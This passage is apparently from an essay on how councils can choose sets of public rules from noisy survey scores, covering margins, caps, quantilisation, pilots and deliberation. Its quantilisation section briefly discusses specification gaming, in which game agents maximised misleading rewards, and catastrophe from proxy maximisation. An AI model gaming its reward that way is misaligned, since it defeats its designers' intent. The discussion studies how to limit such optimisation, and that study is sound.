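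A simpler summary takes one extra solver run per norm. The analyst reverses the solver's decision on that norm, solves again, and records how much the highest total falls. In the earlier example, four norms have estimates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first two are incompatible. Leaving out norm 3 lowers the total by 0.5 and leaving out norm 4 lowers it by 0.4, but replacing norm 1 with norm 2 lowers it by only 0.2. With a margin of 0.3, the decisions on norms 3 and 4 are settled, and only the choice between norms 1 and 2 is open.

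The margin should reflect the noise in the difference between two sets. Norms in both sets add nothing to that noise. If each norm has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 0.42 if they differ by two norms and 1.34 if they differ by 20, so a margin set at a fixed percentage of the total can't suit both cases.

### Settling near-ties

When the scores don't show which of two rule sets is better, the council needs another way to choose, such as keeping existing rules or preferring whichever rule is easier to reverse. It should announce this tie-breaker before running the solver. Otherwise, officials could pick a favourite from the list and then find a reason for it.

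Another possible ground is a presumption against prohibition. For example, a government might prohibit an action only if the prohibition scores above 0.1. If the true score of the Czech permission were 0.07 with a standard error of 0.1, the chance of a mistaken prohibition would drop from 24 to 4 per cent. But if the permission's true score were −0.07, the chance of a mistaken permission would rise from 24 to 62 per cent. The presumption makes sense if wrongly banning something is worse than wrongly allowing it. That is a moral judgement, and the government should state it.

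The ranking of values can also break ties. Serramia and colleagues suggest using labels to describe how norms affect values, and these labels can express several degrees of promotion and demotion. The council could then prefer the near-tied set with more norms in the highest class. A wrong label does less harm in a tie-break than it would if labels decided the whole choice, because the council can lose no more estimated value than the margin.

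### Caps on rules and candidates

Capping the number of rules adds a constraint to the program. The cap reduces the total disappointment, but it can reduce the true value of the chosen rules by far more. The next table shows the effect of a ten-rule cap on the two earlier towns with 100 compatible proposals whose true scores average 0.2.

| Town | Disappointment, no cap | Disappointment, cap of ten | True total, no cap | True total, cap of ten |
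|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar proposals, poor judgements | 9.3 | 4.9 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Varied proposals, good judgements | 1.0 | 0.5 | 24 | 6.9 |

Both towns lose most of the value they could have had, because most of the rejected proposals were good.

Caps are more useful when rules interfere with one another. In the example of the ten park restrictions, which together did more harm than good, a cap of four would be best, but any cap from one to seven would leave the town better off than having no rules, so the council can benefit without knowing the exact size of the interaction.

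A cap also limits how many mediocre norms can combine to displace a more valuable one. In the airport example, free crossing has twice the utility of each safety norm, so it wins if the cap is one, ties if it is two and loses if it is three. A cap that works for one list may therefore fail for another.

The council can also limit the pool of candidates. In the earlier example with rare clerical slips, the chosen rule's true value averaged 0.23 with 100 candidates and 0.14 with 1,000. A limit of 100 would have helped there, but a council rarely knows which pool size works best. It also has to choose the pool by lot or by a screening that ignores the scores, because keeping the 100 highest-scoring proposals still means searching all of them. Drawing 100 of the 1,411 French proposals by lot would discard 93 per cent of them unread.

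Theory supports some restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximises a crude proxy. It also shows that, however little information the designers supply, some proxy beats the status quo if optimised weakly enough. But the theorem only proves that such a proxy exists, so a council can't use it to choose a cap.

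### Drawing from the top tenth

Quantilisation limits the search by choosing at random among options with high estimated value. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, weighted by frequency. It ranks these options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them in proportion to its trusted probability.

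Keeping a fraction q multiplies the probability of each surviving option by 1/q and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Expected harm is the sum of each option's probability times its harm, so it can't exceed 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.1, the limit is ten times the trusted distribution's expected harm. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

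Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely rule sets. One would cause a harm of 100 and the others none, so the expected harm is 0.1. Because of some error, the harmful rule set also has the highest estimated score.

| Method | Average estimate, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the whole distribution | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
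| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% | 1 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 2.7 | 10% | 10 |
| Ordinary solver | 3.2 | 100% | 100 |

With a q of 0.1, the town keeps more than half of the solver's estimated gain and has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster. A divergence budget limits only the average departure from the original distribution, whereas a quantiliser limits the probability of each option.

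Repetition weakens the protection. If the town made such a draw every year for a century, the chance of the disaster occurring at least once would be 63 per cent. Some harms also come from combinations of decisions. Two separate draws with a q of 0.1 can make a harmful pair of choices 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly.

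*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where the score also misses benefits. Let k be the average amount by which estimates exceed true values across the trusted distribution, and let c be the most by which any estimate can fall below the true value. When q is 0.1, the guaranteed value is the quantiliser's average estimate minus 10k and minus 9c. The 9c is subtracted because unscored benefits in some trusted options can offset serious harm in others when k is averaged. If a rule set could be worth 0.5 more than its estimate, the guarantee drops by 4.5, which would make it useless for most of the rule sets discussed so far.

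Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games with misleading rewards. One game rewarded an agent for leaning forward when it was supposed to hop, and the agent that maximised the reward fell over. Quantilisers trained on human play beat the maximisers in all three games. The strictest quantiliser was clearly better at hopping than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

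*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still lists quantilisers as a possible approach to AI design, because they might be easier to correct than maximisers. *Embedded Agency* objects that the source of a trusted distribution is unclear, and that making q smaller can seem to improve results until a sudden failure.

The objection is serious for rule sets, because most councils probably have no good trusted distribution to draw from. Drawing uniformly from all sound sets would mostly produce combinations that no town has tried. Rule sets in force in other towns are better tested, but there may be only a few hundred, written for different places, and a quantiliser drawing from them could never choose a new proposal. Using the solver's results on resampled judgements wouldn't solve the problem, because they already favour overestimated rules. A council could ask many citizens'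 panels to draft one set each, but 100 panels would leave only ten drafts in the top tenth.

Choosing public rules by lot also needs a defence. Many countries draw jurors by lot, which spreads a burden among people with equal claims. But a rule binds everyone, and a resident fined for playing music at 10.30 p.m. can reasonably ask why the limit is 10 rather than 11. "The draw came out that way" is a poor answer if the council had a reason to prefer 11. It is more acceptable when the options are nearly tied and the council has published the list and the odds beforehand. A lottery also gives campaigners less reason to tailor proposals to the formula.

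The council must then accept the result. If it redraws until it likes the outcome, it has chosen the rule itself and the guarantee no longer applies. Removing unacceptable sets before a single draw is safer, though removing half the shortlist raises the limit from 10 times the trusted harm to 20 times.

### Where to spend further polling

More answers are worth collecting only if they could change the chosen set. They are more likely to do so when a norm's estimate is close, relative to the noise, to the point where the solver's decision would change. If every score has a standard error of 0.1, learning the exact truth about the Czech adoption question would add about 0.03 to the expected true score. For the Czech divorce question, where permission scored 0.25, it would add about 0.0004. For the Swedish questions, it would add practically nothing.

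Most of the benefit of better information usually comes from a few norms. In the town with varied proposals and good judgements, about 20 of the 100 norms have estimates within one standard error of zero, and these account for roughly 85 per cent of what perfect information could add. The council should poll the norms just below zero as well as those just above it, because polling only those above would reveal overrated norms but miss underrated ones.

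Within a norm, the sample for each value should be proportional to its relevance, if answers vary equally for all values. With four values in strict order, the top value gets 53 per cent of the interviews and the bottom one 7 per cent. This lowers the variance of the score by a third compared with an equal split, which would need 51 per cent more interviews to achieve the same variance.

If a near-tie depends on a question that people may have misread, the council should spend the money on rewording the question instead of on more interviews.

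### Pilots, reviews and expiry clauses

Once a rule is in force, the council can measure its effects directly. Gupta and colleagues' example of 100 options, each worth 1 or −1, shows how much a review can add. After three measurements of each option, the decision maker adopts about 12 good options and nine bad ones, with a true total of 2.97.

Suppose the decision maker then reviews the adopted options by measuring each one three more times, and drops those whose new average is negative. About 11 good options and one bad one remain, and the true total rises to 10.0. Measuring all 100 options six times at the start would give only 9.8 and take 600 measurements instead of about 366. The review is more efficient because it remeasures only the adopted options, which the noise may have favoured. Before the review, however, people live under about nine bad rules.

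The gain comes from the measurements, and an expiry date only provides an occasion to make them. If the council renews every rule without measuring, the total stays at 2.97, and if it lets every rule lapse, the total is 0.

Legislatures have extended some temporary laws and let others expire. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act powers that were about to expire. But it let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it. These cases show that a deadline can force a vote without making anyone act on evidence, though they can't show how often expiry clauses improve the law. A council could require a published measurement before any renewal.

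Pilots can give better estimates of a rule's value. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre. Traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended, which is good evidence that the charge caused the drop. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, so a survey then would have underrated it. Afterwards, a narrow majority in the city voted to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Most voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it, so the result also depended on which residents the authorities asked.

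A program that works in one place may not work elsewhere, as happened with the job training in San Jose. A council should therefore pilot a rule at several sites and judge it by the results from all of them, not just the best one. It should also choose the sites at random, because if it tries a quiet-hours rule in the park that had the most complaints last year, complaints will probably fall there even if the rule does nothing.

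A pilot can test a single rule or a whole rule set. Applying all ten park restrictions in one of the town's four parks would reveal the drop in visitors that the additive score misses. Pilots work less well when a rule's effects are slow or when people wait for a temporary rule to end, and they are no help if the harm is irreversible.

### A short list or a single answer

Accepting the solver's single answer is quick and leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it ignores everything outside the score. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, show how much those omissions can matter. They interviewed eleven people with different roles in or around a German university about their objectives, and used the answers to generate 691 energy plans for the campus, each costing at most 30 per cent more than the cheapest. In a second round of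 interviews, the participants said how they weighed the objectives.

The cheapest plan, which an ordinary solver would have returned, ranked between 50th and 200th for the participants. No plan was in everybody's top 10 per cent. But all the plans in those top groups ran the geothermal plant and the data centre's waste-heat recovery at full capacity, so the participants agreed on part of the answer. The solver considered only cost, so the comparison shows the effect of missing objectives, not of noisy estimates.

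Most participants also rejected the implications of adding up scores. Bergup and colleagues therefore used a formula in which a strong result on one objective only partly makes up for a weak result on another. With two equally weighted objectives, an additive score would rate a plan that scores 0.9 and 0.1 the same as a plan that scores 0.5 on both, but this formula gives the first plan 0.34 and the second 0.5. Participants in a norm-selection exercise might object to the alignment score for the same reason.

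People can also choose badly from a list. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) let 126 residents of the Arctic town of Longyearbyen design its energy system with sliders. The sliders allowed only workable designs that cost up to 125 per cent more than the cheapest. The median design cost 91 per cent more, yet the median participant said afterwards that an extra 15 per cent would be acceptable.

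Participants may not have understood the cost, or may have expected the Norwegian government to pay. Most sessions lasted between 5 and 20 minutes, and as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet. Still, people who called a measure a priority chose designs that did better on it, on average, than other people's designs, for every measure except the price of heat. Vågerö and colleagues suggest showing the cost as a household bill. A narrower margin would also have limited the damage from any misunderstanding.

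Deliberation over a short list adds the most when the group has information that the survey didn't capture. Suppose five rule sets have equal estimates, their true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the group's own assessments have independent errors of the same size. The group's favourite is then better than a random pick by 0.25 on average. If the group only repeats the survey's errors, deliberation adds nothing. The simulated societies described earlier are of little help in judging this, because their agents wrote rules from scratch instead of choosing from a list.

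A council can combine the two approaches by adopting the norms that appear in every near-best set and asking a panel to deliberate over the rest. The panel should see how far each option's estimated value falls below the highest estimate and who would bear the loss. If the panel wants a set outside the margin, it should name what the score omits so the council can measure it before the next review.
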